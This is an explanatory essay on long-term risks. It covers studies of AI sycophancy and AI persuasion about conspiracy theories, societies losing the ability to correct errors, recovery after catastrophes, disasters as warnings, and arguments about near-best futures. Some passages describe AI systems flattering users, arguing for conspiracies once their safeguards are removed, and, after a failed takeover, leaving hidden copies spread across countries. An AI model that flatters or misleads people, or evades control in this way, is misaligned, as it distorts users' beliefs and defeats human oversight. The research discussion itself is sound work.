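Users rate flattering conversations higher than average, so training on their ratings could reinforce flattery. To test part of this process, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite harmful deference, generated 32 answers to each, and used a standard preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will like, to choose among them. Choosing the highest-scoring answers barely changed how common harmful ones were. Training of this kind may therefore not make flattery steadily worse, but it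 does little to remove it.

Personalised AI would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. In the model from *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, a single user and her AI can lock in a false belief if the AI gives her opinion a weight of 1 and she gives its opinion a weight of 1.1. Few people trust a chatbot more than themselves on every subject, but a lonely or frightened person might, and so might a head of state whose advisers are afraid to disagree.

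### AI that corrects false beliefs

The abilities that make AI good at misleading people also make it good at correcting them. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had an AI argue against it. Belief fell by 14.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 1.4 points among people who discussed an unrelated topic. Of those who started on the "true" side of the scale, 23% ended on the "false" side, compared with 1.5% in the comparison group.

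Their experiments also showed that the effect depended largely on facts and reasoning. When the AI had to persuade without them, belief fell by only 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 for the normal version in the same experiment. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, nor did presenting the exchange as a debate. A single message achieved about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. People who hold strange beliefs are evidently still open to evidence, which is encouraging for societies that can provide it.

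Claims that only look like evidence also persuade people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had an AI argue for or against it. With its safeguards removed, OpenAI's GPT-4o raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary version had effects of about the same size. Participants' trust in AI rose more after it had argued for the theory than against it.

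Two results from these experiments are more hopeful. When researchers told the ordinary model to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by just 4.6 points, while its ability to lower belief hardly changed. And when a second AI conversation corrected the lies, belief fell below its original level. However, those corrections happened because the researchers knew who had been misled and arranged the second conversations. A society that can no longer tell what is true would lack people who could do this.

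AI's effect on what groups learn also depends on its design. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that gathers a population's beliefs and feeds them back. If the AI updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data improves learning across a broad range of conditions. In the model, several local systems, each trained on nearby people or a particular topic, improve learning in every case, and replacing them with one global system worsens learning about at least one topic.

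### A slow route to catastrophe

A society's declining ability to tell what is true could be an outcome in its own right or only a condition that makes other bad outcomes more likely. The strongest case for the second view comes from Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative existential risks. A decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing power. An accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

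In Kasirzadeh's scenario, manipulation, hacking, surveillance and mass unemployment have weakened societies around the world by 2040. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Financial markets crash, people riot, and years of disinformation have left them too divided to restore order. Countries overwhelmed by their own crises cannot coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Without the earlier damage, the world might have survived the same blackout, so the attack is only the last in a chain of causes, like the supervolcano in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's example.

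Error correction could greatly affect a civilisation's chance of survival. Suppose a civilisation makes one potentially fatal mistake every decade. If it catches 99% of such mistakes in time, the chance that at least one gets through in a century is about 10%. If it catches only 80%, the chance is about 89%.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or failing to recover, and replies that the modern world is far more connected. During COVID-19, for example, a local outbreak disrupted economies worldwide. That is good evidence that a shock can spread, but not that the damage would be permanent, since connections also let unharmed regions send help. A second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic and calls for better monitoring, but does not say where the critical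 thresholds lie. Without rough estimates of those thresholds, it will be hard to tell an accumulating catastrophe from a run of ordinary bad years.

### A rich, free society that cannot see its mistakes

A society could never collapse and still have no way to find out whether, as a whole, it has got something important wrong. It could have fair elections, independent courts and a free press, and everyone in it could be rich and get excellent advice from AI about their health, careers and marriages. Acemoglu and colleagues' model of knowledge collapse ends in a similar state, in which people get high-quality personal advice but have no shared understanding.

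Such a society would still correct some errors, such as a bad bridge design, because everyone can see when a bridge falls down. It would be worst at noticing mistakes that hurt only those who can't complain, or whose effects take centuries to appear. Suppose it runs trillions of AI systems and wrongly believes that they feel nothing. Its citizens are free to campaign for those systems, but never discover a reason to. The society could then be producing more suffering than there has been in all of human history, even without a tyrant or a disaster.

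If permanent autocracy counts as an outcome because it locks in who decides, then a permanent inability to correct errors should also count, because it locks in humanity's mistakes. The harm does come from the particular mistakes, so a society that happened to be right about AI systems and everything else of importance would lose very little, unless understanding the world is valuable for its own sake. But permanent autocracy could also turn out well, if the dictator happened to be wise and kind. A temporary inability to correct errors is better described as a condition that makes other outcomes likelier.

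Losing the ability to tell what is true could even be an existential catastrophe under Greaves's definition, which compares the loss of expected value with the loss from extinction. Suppose the future is worth 100 if society gets one major moral question right, 10 if it gets it wrong, and 0 if humanity dies out. A society that can correct itself has a 90% chance of getting it right, so its future has an expected value of 91. A society stuck with its first guess has a 50% chance, which gives 55. The difference is about 40% of what extinction would destroy, below even the lenient threshold of 50%. If there are two such questions, and getting either wrong reduces the value to 10, the expected values are about 83 and 33. The loss is then about 61%, which passes the lenient threshold but not the stricter one of 90%.

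None of the experiments comes close to showing a permanent loss of this kind. They lasted months at most, and everyone in them lived in a society where other people could still check the facts. But a rich society might be slow to notice the early stages, because wealth softens the consequences of mistakes. Its citizens would also have to recognize the problem using the same mental abilities that were failing them. If they asked their AI systems whether they had become too dependent on AI, they would have no independent way to check the answer.

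## Catastrophes from which civilisation recovers

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the war with survivors, and wrote that most people think the opposite.

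Parfit's reason was how much time may be left. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, so nearly all of human history could still lie ahead. Utilitarians would regret the loss of happiness in all those future lives. Parfit thought people who see little value in a mere sum of happiness could agree with them if they care about science, art and progress towards a just world. He expected the highest achievements in these areas to come in future centuries.

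Longtermists, who hold that what matters most about our actions is their effect on the far future, often distinguish most sharply between catastrophes that leave survivors and those that kill everyone. In a world of 8 billion people, a war that killed 99% would cause 7.92 billion deaths. A war that killed everyone would add only 80 million more, but it would also prevent all later human lives.

This argument depends on two assumptions, that the survivors rebuild and that what they build lasts. David Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward* shows how much the second matters. In its simplest model, every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk of extinction. If that risk is 0.1% per century, the future has an expected value of about 999 centuries like ours, but if it is 20%, the expected value is only four.

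Suppose the war with survivors wipes out the value of the next three centuries. If the risk of extinction is 0.1% per century, the war destroys about three centuries' worth of value, and extinction would destroy another 996. At 20%, the war destroys about 1.95 centuries' worth and extinction another 2.05. These losses are nearly equal, so counting the 7.92 billion deaths could make the war the greater loss, as the popular view holds. Parfit's conclusion is much safer if the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level, which Thorstad doubts.

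### What has to recover

Recovery can refer to population, technical knowledge, institutions, or the range of futures still open to humanity. These need not return together.

Population is the easiest part of recovery to measure. If 80 million survivors increased by 2% a year, there would be 8 billion people again after about 230 years. At 1% a year it would take about 460. Technical knowledge has recovered when people can again make things like antibiotics and microchips. Institutions have recovered when people can again settle disputes, raise taxes and organise large projects. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a recovered civilisation need not have the same institutions or technologies as ours. It also warns against treating a long delay as proof of permanent loss. A society that still ploughs with oxen 500 years after a catastrophe might industrialise in the next 500.

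Regaining the first three doesn't guarantee the fourth. Imagine that an engineered virus kills half of humanity. One alliance sealed its bases in time and has the only working vaccine factory and most of the remaining robot soldiers. It vaccinates any country that accepts a permanent garrison. Eighty years later, there are 8 billion people, the universities teach everything they taught before, and every country has a parliament. But no parliament can remove the garrisons, and the alliance alone decides who may build advanced AI or settle other planets.

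After a catastrophe, the world could recover completely by the usual statistics even though humanity had lost most of the futures it could have chosen. Civilisation has fully recovered only if it regains those options too.

### How AI could contribute to a disaster

An engineered pandemic, perhaps made by a small group with an AI system's help, would kill people but leave buildings and machines intact. Recovery would depend on keeping enough workers at farms, waterworks and power stations, and on a vaccine or another way to stop the virus returning. The AI system and the instructions it produced might also survive, so people would have to prevent a second attack while dealing with the first.

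Infrastructure could fail because of an AI-assisted cyberattack or a fault in a system that many services share. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes how such failures can reinforce themselves. Telephone networks need electricity, and repair crews need telephones, so a blackout can delay its own repair. A country could have plenty of engineers and spare parts but no way of bringing them together. Its backup systems might also depend on the same network. Recovery would require radios that work without the grid and people who can run essential services by hand. Turning off the faulty AI might not help at first if hospitals and food warehouses couldn't work without it.

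AI could also contribute to a war, for example by giving a false warning of attack or by leaving leaders too little time to think. After a large nuclear war, smoke could block enough sunlight to cause year-round frosts in most areas. Survivors would need stored food, fish, or crops that tolerate cold and dim light, possibly for up to a decade. They would also need a peace agreement, since the governments that started the war might still have weapons.

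A failed AI takeover could leave behind copies of the AI that are hard to find. If these were spread across several countries, shutting down one data centre would not prove that the danger was over. People would have to rebuild communications using computers they had reason to distrust, and the best tools for inspecting those computers might be other AI systems. These problems could delay recovery for years, even if the fighting did little physical damage.

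### Would the survivors rebuild?

Very few people have studied this question in depth. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* names Rodriguez as the person who may have spent the most time on it. In research funded by the Forethought Foundation, Rodriguez defines collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems, such as power, transport and industrial farming, for more than six months. She then asks whether collapse would lead to extinction within about a generation, in three cases:

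| Deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Her judgement of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

In the mildest case, civilisation might not collapse. Most of the experts Rodriguez consulted thought it exceedingly unlikely that critical systems would fail everywhere, though one told her that some specialists expect the economy to fail if 40% of people die or stop working.

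If they did fail, leftover supplies could keep some survivors alive for one to ten years while they learned to feed themselves. One to two billion people are subsistence farmers and already know how. Everyone else would find it hard to learn. More than 100 well-equipped explorers on the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the local Inuit did. Rodriguez guesses that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to between 80,000 and 8,000.

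Rodriguez is optimistic largely because the survivors would live in many separate groups. If 8 million people lived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that every group would die out is about 1 in 3,000. This assumes that the groups' fates are independent, and she warns that the calculation underestimates the risk if they are not. Adding a 5% chance of something that kills every group would make extinction about 150 times as likely.

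A hostile AI might reach everyone at once, unlike droughts and local epidemics. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, notes that a superintelligent AI could seek out the last survivors, which a nuclear winter cannot do. Rodriguez's reasoning therefore applies much better to AI-assisted pandemics and wars than to an ongoing takeover attempt.

Surviving is also easier than regaining modern technology. In a later draft, Rodriguez imagines that the survivors' descendants return to hunting and gathering. She guesses that recovery would then take 100 to 3,700 years in the best case and 1,000 to 33,000 years in a pessimistic one. The descendants would have less easy-to-reach fossil fuel than people had the first time, but they could use scrap metal, copy old engines and read surviving books.

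In the draft, Rodriguez puts the odds of recovery at between 97% and 99.99%. She gets these figures by comparing the recovery time with the risk of natural extinction, which she takes to be 1 in 870,000 per year. The odds therefore measure how likely people are to survive for long enough, assuming they would industrialise eventually. They don't include the possibility that people survive for a million years without industrialising again. Rodriguez warns that parts of the draft are probably substantially wrong. She now thinks stagnation is somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming could make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

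*Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse* reports a more pessimistic argument by the philosopher Karim Jebari. Many societies invented farming independently, but only one industrialised on its own, even though China and Bengal seem to have had most of what they needed. Industrialisation may therefore have been luck. Rodriguez replies that 18th-century Britain already traded with much of the world, so its inventions spread before anyone else had time to industrialise independently. The evidence fits both explanations because there is only one case of independent industrialisation to study.

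Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated ten possible futures over 1,000 years. In their model, a civilisation uses up resources each year and collapses when they run out or when a random disaster strikes. It then lies dormant before restarting with a fraction of its original resources. In one scenario, an authoritarian state under resource stress, the original stock lasts about 333 years if no disaster comes first. After 40 dormant years, the state restarts with 15% of that stock, enough for another 50 years, whereas 30% would be enough for 100.

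Across the ten futures, civilisation was active between 38% and 100% of the time. The results depended most on how fast people used up resources and how much they regained after a collapse. But Blanco and colleagues chose most of these values to fit the stories behind the scenarios, and recovery always follows collapse in their equations. The simulation can be used to study what speeds up recovery, but not to estimate how likely recovery is.

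### If advanced AI survives the disaster

Rodriguez wrote her draft in 2019 and 2020, when no chatbot could have taught someone to make sulphuric acid, which survivors would eventually need to turn crushed bones into good fertiliser. Today, someone with a laptop, a solar panel and a downloaded AI model could ask for instructions. This would help most after the last people who had worked in factories and power stations had died, which is when Rodriguez expects a society to lose much of its knowledge.

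Survivors might not be able to use AI for long. A hard drive can hold a large AI model, but running it takes working chips, and making new chips takes factories with suppliers in many countries. Survivors might have a model that is better at engineering than any human, but no working chips to run it on.

Recovery would be very different if data centres and automated factories also survived. If their output doubled every year, it would grow a hundredfold in under seven years, while the human population would take about 230 years to grow that much even at 2% a year. Machines could do most of the work long before there were many people again, so the economy and the army would no longer depend on people. Kulveit and colleagues expect human influence to erode under this condition, which here would arrive within a decade rather than gradually.

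AI that survived the collapse could also make it easier for a small group to take over. Whoever controlled the last large data centre might have no competitors and no government able to regulate them. And if people rebuilt the AI that had caused the disaster before they had rebuilt any means of controlling it, they could soon face a second disaster. Fast technical recovery could therefore be worse than slow recovery if institutions don't keep up.

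### What a disaster does to politics and values

Rozendal divides the possible consequences of a global disaster into extinction, collapse followed by recovery, and disruption without collapse. Drawing on work by the philosopher Nick Beckstead, Rozendal argues that disruption would probably make the long-term future worse. It could reverse social progress, make dangerous technologies harder to regulate, give authoritarian movements an opportunity and increase conflict between countries. A more abstract argument is that if a society can change for the worse in more ways than for the better, a large random shock is more likely to harm it than to improve it.

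Rozendal doesn't expect a civilisation that collapses and recovers to be much better or worse than ours, because we know too little about how it would develop. But Beckstead's reasons seem to apply to collapse as well. Frightened people might accept a dictator whether half the world's governments had fallen or all of them. A commenter on *Irrecoverable collapse* worries that a catastrophe could raise the risk of later global totalitarianism, or lead to AI with worse values. Another replies that any world government needs advanced technology and a highly organised society, so civilisation would already have largely recovered. That is true, but people could regain their technology and organisation under such a government and still not have the options they had before.

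Past disasters have changed societies and their politics for better and for worse. The Black Death killed between 23% and 60% of Europeans. Some historians argue that it left survivors much richer, and that the resulting high wages later encouraged people to invent labour-saving machines. During the plague, mobs murdered Jews in many towns after accusing them of poisoning wells. The First World War led to the League of Nations but also helped bring Mussolini and Hitler to power. These cases are too few, and too different from one another, to show whether harm or improvement is more common.

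### Disasters as warnings

The best evidence that catastrophes can improve safety comes from much smaller disasters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes how the United States began requiring new drugs to be approved before sale only after the medicine sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. The thalidomide tragedy of 1957–1961 led to further requirements, and aviation standards rose sharply after a crash over the Grand Canyon in 1956. But regulation can also come without a disaster. Leaders of the aviation industry campaigned for the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they believed aircraft could not succeed commercially without federal safety standards.

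Responses to AI incidents have been mixed. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users excessively, and withdrew it within days. This fixed one product, but when Sharma and colleagues examined conversations with Anthropic's Claude from December 2025, flattery was still the most common way Claude distorted users' beliefs.

*Warning shots* counts the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI discussed in an August 2026 post, among the less harmful warnings that can draw attention to the dangers of AI. The essay reports that concern has grown very fast since the start of 2026. It attributes this partly to deliberate efforts such as *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of AI companies, so the incident's own effect is hard to judge.

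People can also get used to incidents. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), which cites the same OpenAI post, takes its title from a term sociologists applied to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Hot gas had damaged seals on earlier shuttle flights. Each safe landing made the damage seem more acceptable to engineers, until Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing all seven people on board.

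For a disaster to work as a warning, people have to draw the right lesson from it. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that they need to understand in advance what such an event would mean. *Will there be warning shots?*, a web page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an example of the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might respond that they must hurry to build better AI for defending against pandemics. The page also argues that a superintelligence wouldn't make a clumsy mistake that gives people time to stop it, so any warning would probably come from a much weaker system. People could then conclude that the weaker system was the whole problem.

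Governments might also be too busy to act. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* suggests that a severe pandemic could overwhelm them while barely slowing AI development. By the time they could turn their attention to AI, it might be too late to control it.

Large disasters are probably less useful as warnings than the history of drug and aircraft safety suggests. Sulfanilamide killed about one American in a million, so courts, newspapers, chemists and Congress could all respond. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would frighten people far more, but it would also kill many of those who could learn from it and might destroy the institutions they worked in.

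Some people who worry about AI hope that a disaster will serve as a warning. Suppose the chance of a later existential catastrophe is 20%, and then a disaster kills 800 million people. The later risk falls to 10% if people learn from the disaster, but rises to 30% if it mainly damages politics. If there is a 60% chance that people learn, the later risk averages 18%. If there is only a 40% chance, it averages 22%, so the disaster would increase the later risk as well as killing 800 million people.

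The first of these results is a poor reason to allow a disaster, even for someone who counts only the far future, because nobody knows which odds are right, and nobody can ensure that a virus expected to kill a tenth of humanity will stop there. Letting 800 million people die to teach everyone else a lesson would also be monstrous. Better safeguards can come without a disaster, as the Air Commerce Act shows. Many of the safeguards that people hope a disaster would bring, such as better tests of AI systems and tighter control of dangerous biology, could prevent that disaster.

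## Prosperous futures that fall far short of the best

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, argue in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that humanity could avoid takeover, dictatorship and disaster and still achieve only a small part of what was possible. They call a near-best future a "eutopia", and think only a narrow range of likely futures would qualify.

The test case is common-sense utopia, a peaceful world of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds that people there can live on Earth or elsewhere and do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They can choose among many cultures, science keeps advancing without endangering anyone, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer.

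A common-sense utopia could still hold only a tiny fraction of attainable value because it is small. About 10²² star systems are within reach. If each could support an equally large and happy population, and value grows in proportion to the number of happy lives, the utopia achieves one part in 10²² of what was possible. Lives could also be much better than the best ones people live now, since humans did not evolve to be happy.

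In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warns that such small fractions make a future sound barren. He writes that the joy, freedom and discovery in common-sense utopia would be entirely real and could far exceed all the good humanity has achieved so far.

### Multiplying and adding

MacAskill and Moorhouse also offer a model in which the value of the future is the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1. One factor might be how well people treat digital minds, and another how much of the reachable universe they use. If there are ten independent factors, and civilisation achieves 80% of the best on each, its share of attainable value is

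0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

So a civilisation that does well at everything ends up with about 11% of the whole. If the factors add instead, and each counts for a tenth of the total, the same civilisation gets 80%. The two methods also differ on what a single failure costs:

| Ten factors | Share if they multiply | Share if they add |
|---|---|---|
| All at 80% | 11% | 80% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 10% | 10% | 91% |
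| All at 99% | 90% | 99% |

Multiplication makes sense when one factor limits the value of another. If people settle half the galaxies, use half the energy there to support living beings, and give those beings lives half as good as possible, they achieve an eighth of the possible value. Addition makes sense when goods are independent, since dull music in one city does not make animals on another planet less happy. A real future would involve both, so the 11% is an illustration and not an estimate.

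The answer also seems to depend on how many factors one lists. Five factors at 80% multiply to about 33%, and 200 multiply to about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a commentary on the series that includes *No Easy Eutopia*, suggests that with hundreds of factors, work on improving the future could be astronomically more important than work on survival. But listing more factors should not by itself make the future worse. If a factor at 80% is the product of two equal factors, each is at about 89%, so splitting it leaves the total unchanged. The model therefore can't produce an estimate until someone justifies both the list and the scores.

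The odds also depend on whether the factors are independent. Suppose each of the ten has an 80% chance of turning out perfect and is otherwise worthless. All ten are then perfect about 11% of the time if they are independent, but 80% of the time if they always succeed or fail together. A civilisation wise enough to treat digital minds well is probably more likely to treat animals well, so the real figure should lie somewhere between the two.

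The commentary's main objection is that a product of positive numbers can never be negative, although a future full of suffering could be worse than nothing. A sum can be negative. For example, if happy humans are worth 10 and miserable digital minds are worth −50, the future is worth −40. Moorhouse replies in the discussion thread that the series left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, and that he doesn't think they are very unlikely.

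### What could be missing

Common-sense utopia has hardly any suffering by definition, but a society could look the same to its citizens and still contain terrible wrongs. *The case for trying to make good futures better* compares one such society, in which intelligent digital beings suffer, to Omelas, Ursula K. Le Guin's fictional city whose happiness depends on one child's misery.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, points out that people could design digital minds that never complain about their servitude and even enjoy it, though it might still be bad for them. Many past victims of injustice won their rights partly by striking, marching and arguing, which these minds would not do.

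Animals can't organise to defend their interests. People slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and most people who eat chicken don't see this as a catastrophe. A richer society might give up factory farming and then make a new mistake, such as filling other planets with forests and wildlife because they are beautiful, without asking whether most of the animals there had lives worth living.

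People could also use the resources of space poorly. They might leave other galaxies empty, or fill them with monuments. They might create vast numbers of beings who get everything they want, although there is more to a good life than satisfied preferences. On some moral views, the greatest loss would be all the happy people who could have existed but never did, and those people could not object.

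Some of these failures would be easier to reverse than others. A society could free its digital workers after a century of campaigning, but that would not undo the harm they had already suffered. It could settle empty galaxies later, except those that had moved out of reach. The division of space might be permanent if defence becomes much easier than attack, which MacAskill and Assadi find plausible because star systems are so far apart. Whoever settled a system first could then keep it, even if they used it badly.

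### Is a good world already close to the best?

One way to resist the whole argument is to say that value has an upper bound. The hundred-billionth happy life might add much less than the first, so that a large and happy population is already near the top. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a general formula for the value V of an outcome o:

V(o) = f(v₁(o) + v₂(o) + … + vₙ(o))

Here vᵢ(o) is the wellbeing of person i, which counts as 0 if that person never exists. The function f always increases with total wellbeing but never exceeds some maximum.

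For example, let W be total wellbeing, measured in billions of wonderful lives, and let the value of a future be f = W / (W + 10), which can never exceed 1. Common-sense utopia, with W at 100, scores 91% and counts as near-best. A civilisation a hundred times larger scores only slightly more, at 99.9%. Today's world scores about 7% if its 8 billion lives are on average a tenth as good as wonderful ones.

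The view that value has an upper bound fits a common intuition that hardly anyone would give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a gamble with a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. If value grows in proportion to wellbeing, the gamble is worth taking whenever the better outcome is more than a thousand times as good as the utopia. It is never worth taking if the upper bound on value is at most a thousand times the value of the utopia.

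It is hard to justify where to put the bound. If we replace the 10 in the formula with 0.01, today's world already gets 99% of the maximum value, which leaves almost nothing to gain. If we replace it with 100,000, common-sense utopia gets 0.1%. The only apparent reason to choose a number in between is that it gives the answer we wanted.

Upper bounds also violate separability, the principle that a choice between two options should not depend on people neither option affects. With a bound, the value of saving humanity depends on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt and on whether happy aliens live in galaxies we will never see.

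Suppose there are such aliens, with a W of 1 million. Adding common-sense utopia to their universe raises its value by about one billionth, while adding a human civilisation a hundred times larger raises it by about 99 billionths. The larger civilisation again adds about a hundred times as much value, because the curve is almost straight over the short stretch that humans can affect. So in a large enough universe, a bounded view can give nearly the same ranking of our options as an unbounded one, and common-sense utopia is again far from the best we could do.

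A further objection concerns suffering. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a "common-sense infernotopia", in which the whole solar system supports beings in excruciating pain. Suppose a device might painlessly prevent this future, but would make it ten times larger if it failed. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, one should use the device only if it has more than a 90% chance of working. But if badness has a lower bound that mirrors the upper bound in the example, a hell with a W of −100 is already 91% as bad as possible, and one ten times larger is only 99% as bad as possible. One should then use the device even if its chance of working is as low as 9%, which seems reckless.

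Perhaps value has an upper bound but no lower bound. The best possible future would then be worth little more than a common-sense utopia, while a future with torture across 10²² star systems would be so bad that even a minuscule chance of it would outweigh everything good. Survival would look like a terrible bet, and a person who adopted the upper bound to defend ordinary happy futures could end up hoping for extinction.

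MacAskill has since proposed a subtler limit in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026). He objects that if only total wellbeing matters, the ideal future would probably consist of endless copies of whichever life produces the most wellbeing per unit of resources. On the saturation view, near-copies of an experience add less and less value, while new kinds of good experience add a lot. This still violates separability, but more mildly, since distant aliens reduce the value of our lives only if their experiences are very similar to ours.

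Using the saturation view to argue that common-sense utopia is close to the best possible future raises two problems. A hundred billion human lives might cover only a small part of the range of possible good experiences, so the best future could still be far better. In its default form, the view also treats bad experiences the same way as good ones, so once enough beings are suffering in a particular way, adding many more hardly makes the world worse. MacAskill admits that the view's implications for very bad worlds are hard to accept.

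### Would survivors find their way to the best?

Even if near-best futures are rare among possible futures, people might reach one by trying. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that very few arrangements of metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because people design them.

Wealth gives one reason for hope. Suppose a person's preferences have the form

U = s(x) + m(y)

where x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on doing good. Economists call such preferences quasilinear if m is a straight line while s flattens out as x grows. For instance, let s(x) be the natural logarithm of x and m(y) be y divided by a million, with both amounts in dollars. An extra dollar for herself is then worth 1/x, and an extra dollar for others is always worth one millionth. She spends her first million on herself and everything after that on others. With $1 billion she gives away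 99.9% of it, although she would have given nothing if she had only $100,000. Someone who cares a tenth as much about doing good keeps $10 million and gives away 99%.

If future people are millions of times richer than we are, and a small share of their wealth satisfies their selfish desires, even weak altruism could lead them to spend most of the rest on others. But some selfish desires may never be satisfied. People might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or want to own more galaxies than their rivals. Others might pursue unselfish goals that aren't actually good, such as building endless temples to a god.

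Billionaires' giving today is weak evidence that very rich people don't run out of other uses for their money. At a 5% return, their combined $16 trillion would earn $800 billion a year. They give away about $50 billion each year, or 6% of those earnings. This may understate their generosity, since some plan to leave most of their money to charity.

Altruistic people would also have to agree on what is good. They already seem to agree on a lot, such as the importance of health and freedom, but health and freedom are useful for almost any purpose. Forethought compares moral reflection to a long walk. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres are still close together, whichever way they went, but after a hundred miles they could be very far apart. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfying preferences both want to cure malaria. With enough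 technology, the first might want to create minds in undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any preferences to satisfy.

Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad logic, which would resolve some moral disagreements. But politicians choose advisers who share their outlook, and ordinary people might do the same with AI. Even people with an impartial adviser might ignore its advice. For example, someone may suspect that after a million years of reflection they would see no reason to favour their partner over a stranger, and still buy their partner a birthday present.

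Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that convergence is unlikely whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, they could seem so strange that people would learn them and not care, or avoid learning them. If there are none, there is little reason to expect people with different starting points to reach the same moral views. Two people could both decide that only pleasure matters and still disagree about which of countless unfamiliar experiences is most pleasant.

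The second half of this argument complicates the thesis that humanity will probably miss most of what is possible. If there are no objective moral truths, a future can fall short only by somebody's standards, and a world that one person considers near-best could be nearly worthless to another. The thesis then means that most of us will not get what we would want after reflection.

### Trade and threats

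People who disagree can still make deals. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, Bob can agree to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both will think the world has improved. On a larger scale, people with common-sense values could turn the Milky Way into their utopia and leave every other galaxy to those who want as many happy lives as possible. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Forethought considers this kind of compromise the most likely route to a future with most of the attainable value.

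Trade works because the first group is easy to satisfy. It works much less well between groups that both want as many resources as they can get. Two religions that each want every galaxy devoted to worshipping their own god can do little better than split the galaxies.

The outcome then depends on how many of the people with unlimited wants have good values. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess very roughly that altruists would be ten times as common among such people as in the whole population. So if only one person in 1,000 has the right altruistic values, people with those values might direct about 1% of the resources that remain after those with limited wants are satisfied. Concentrated power would reduce the chance that anyone with good values had something to trade. A majority could also ban things that only a minority values. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* says the necessary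 combination is very specific and perhaps unlikely: only some people have correct moral views, but those people have significant power.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* makes a more hopeful case. Suppose a thousand people think so much alike that each can expect the others to choose as she does. If one of them spends a dollar on a private project, that project gets a dollar, but if she spends it on a goal they all share, she can expect the goal to get $1,000. She should choose the shared goal even if she values a dollar spent on it a hundred times less. So it might be enough for people to care a little about the same good things. However, the argument relies on treating one's own choice as evidence of what others will do, as in acausal trade, and the shared goal might not be a good one.

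Threats could ruin an otherwise prosperous future. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat millions of them unless he hands over some of his resources. If he gives in, he has fewer resources for what he values, and if he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer.

Carrying out even a few such threats could outweigh the good in an otherwise excellent future. Suppose people spend 99% of all resources well and 1% on carrying out threats, and each percentage point spent well is worth 1. If a point spent on threats does as much harm as a point spent well does good, the future is worth 99 − 1, or 98. If it does a hundred times as much harm, the future is worth 99 − 100, or −1. Kind people are also at a disadvantage because they are less willing to make threats.

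Forethought's conclusions depend on the moral view. If value has an upper bound and goods can fairly easily offset bads, people will probably achieve most of the possible value even if they carry out some threats. If bads weigh much more heavily than goods, they probably won't. If people can prevent threats altogether, compromise should satisfy most views, except those on which value keeps growing in proportion to resources. On those same views, common-sense utopia achieves only a small fraction of the possible value.

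In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to 5–10% after thinking about convergence and trade. The estimate is a judgement not based on data, and it depends on moral assumptions that many people reject.

### If extra lives don't add value

The most dramatic conclusions, such as one part in 10²², rely on the total view, on which the value of an outcome is the sum of all the wellbeing in it. Adding a happy life therefore makes the world better, just as improving an existing life does. Forethought gives the example of falling birth rates in the United States, which would now have over a billion people if women there had continued to have at least four children on average. On the total view, the shift to smaller families was arguably an enormous loss, although most people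 see it as part of becoming a modern country.

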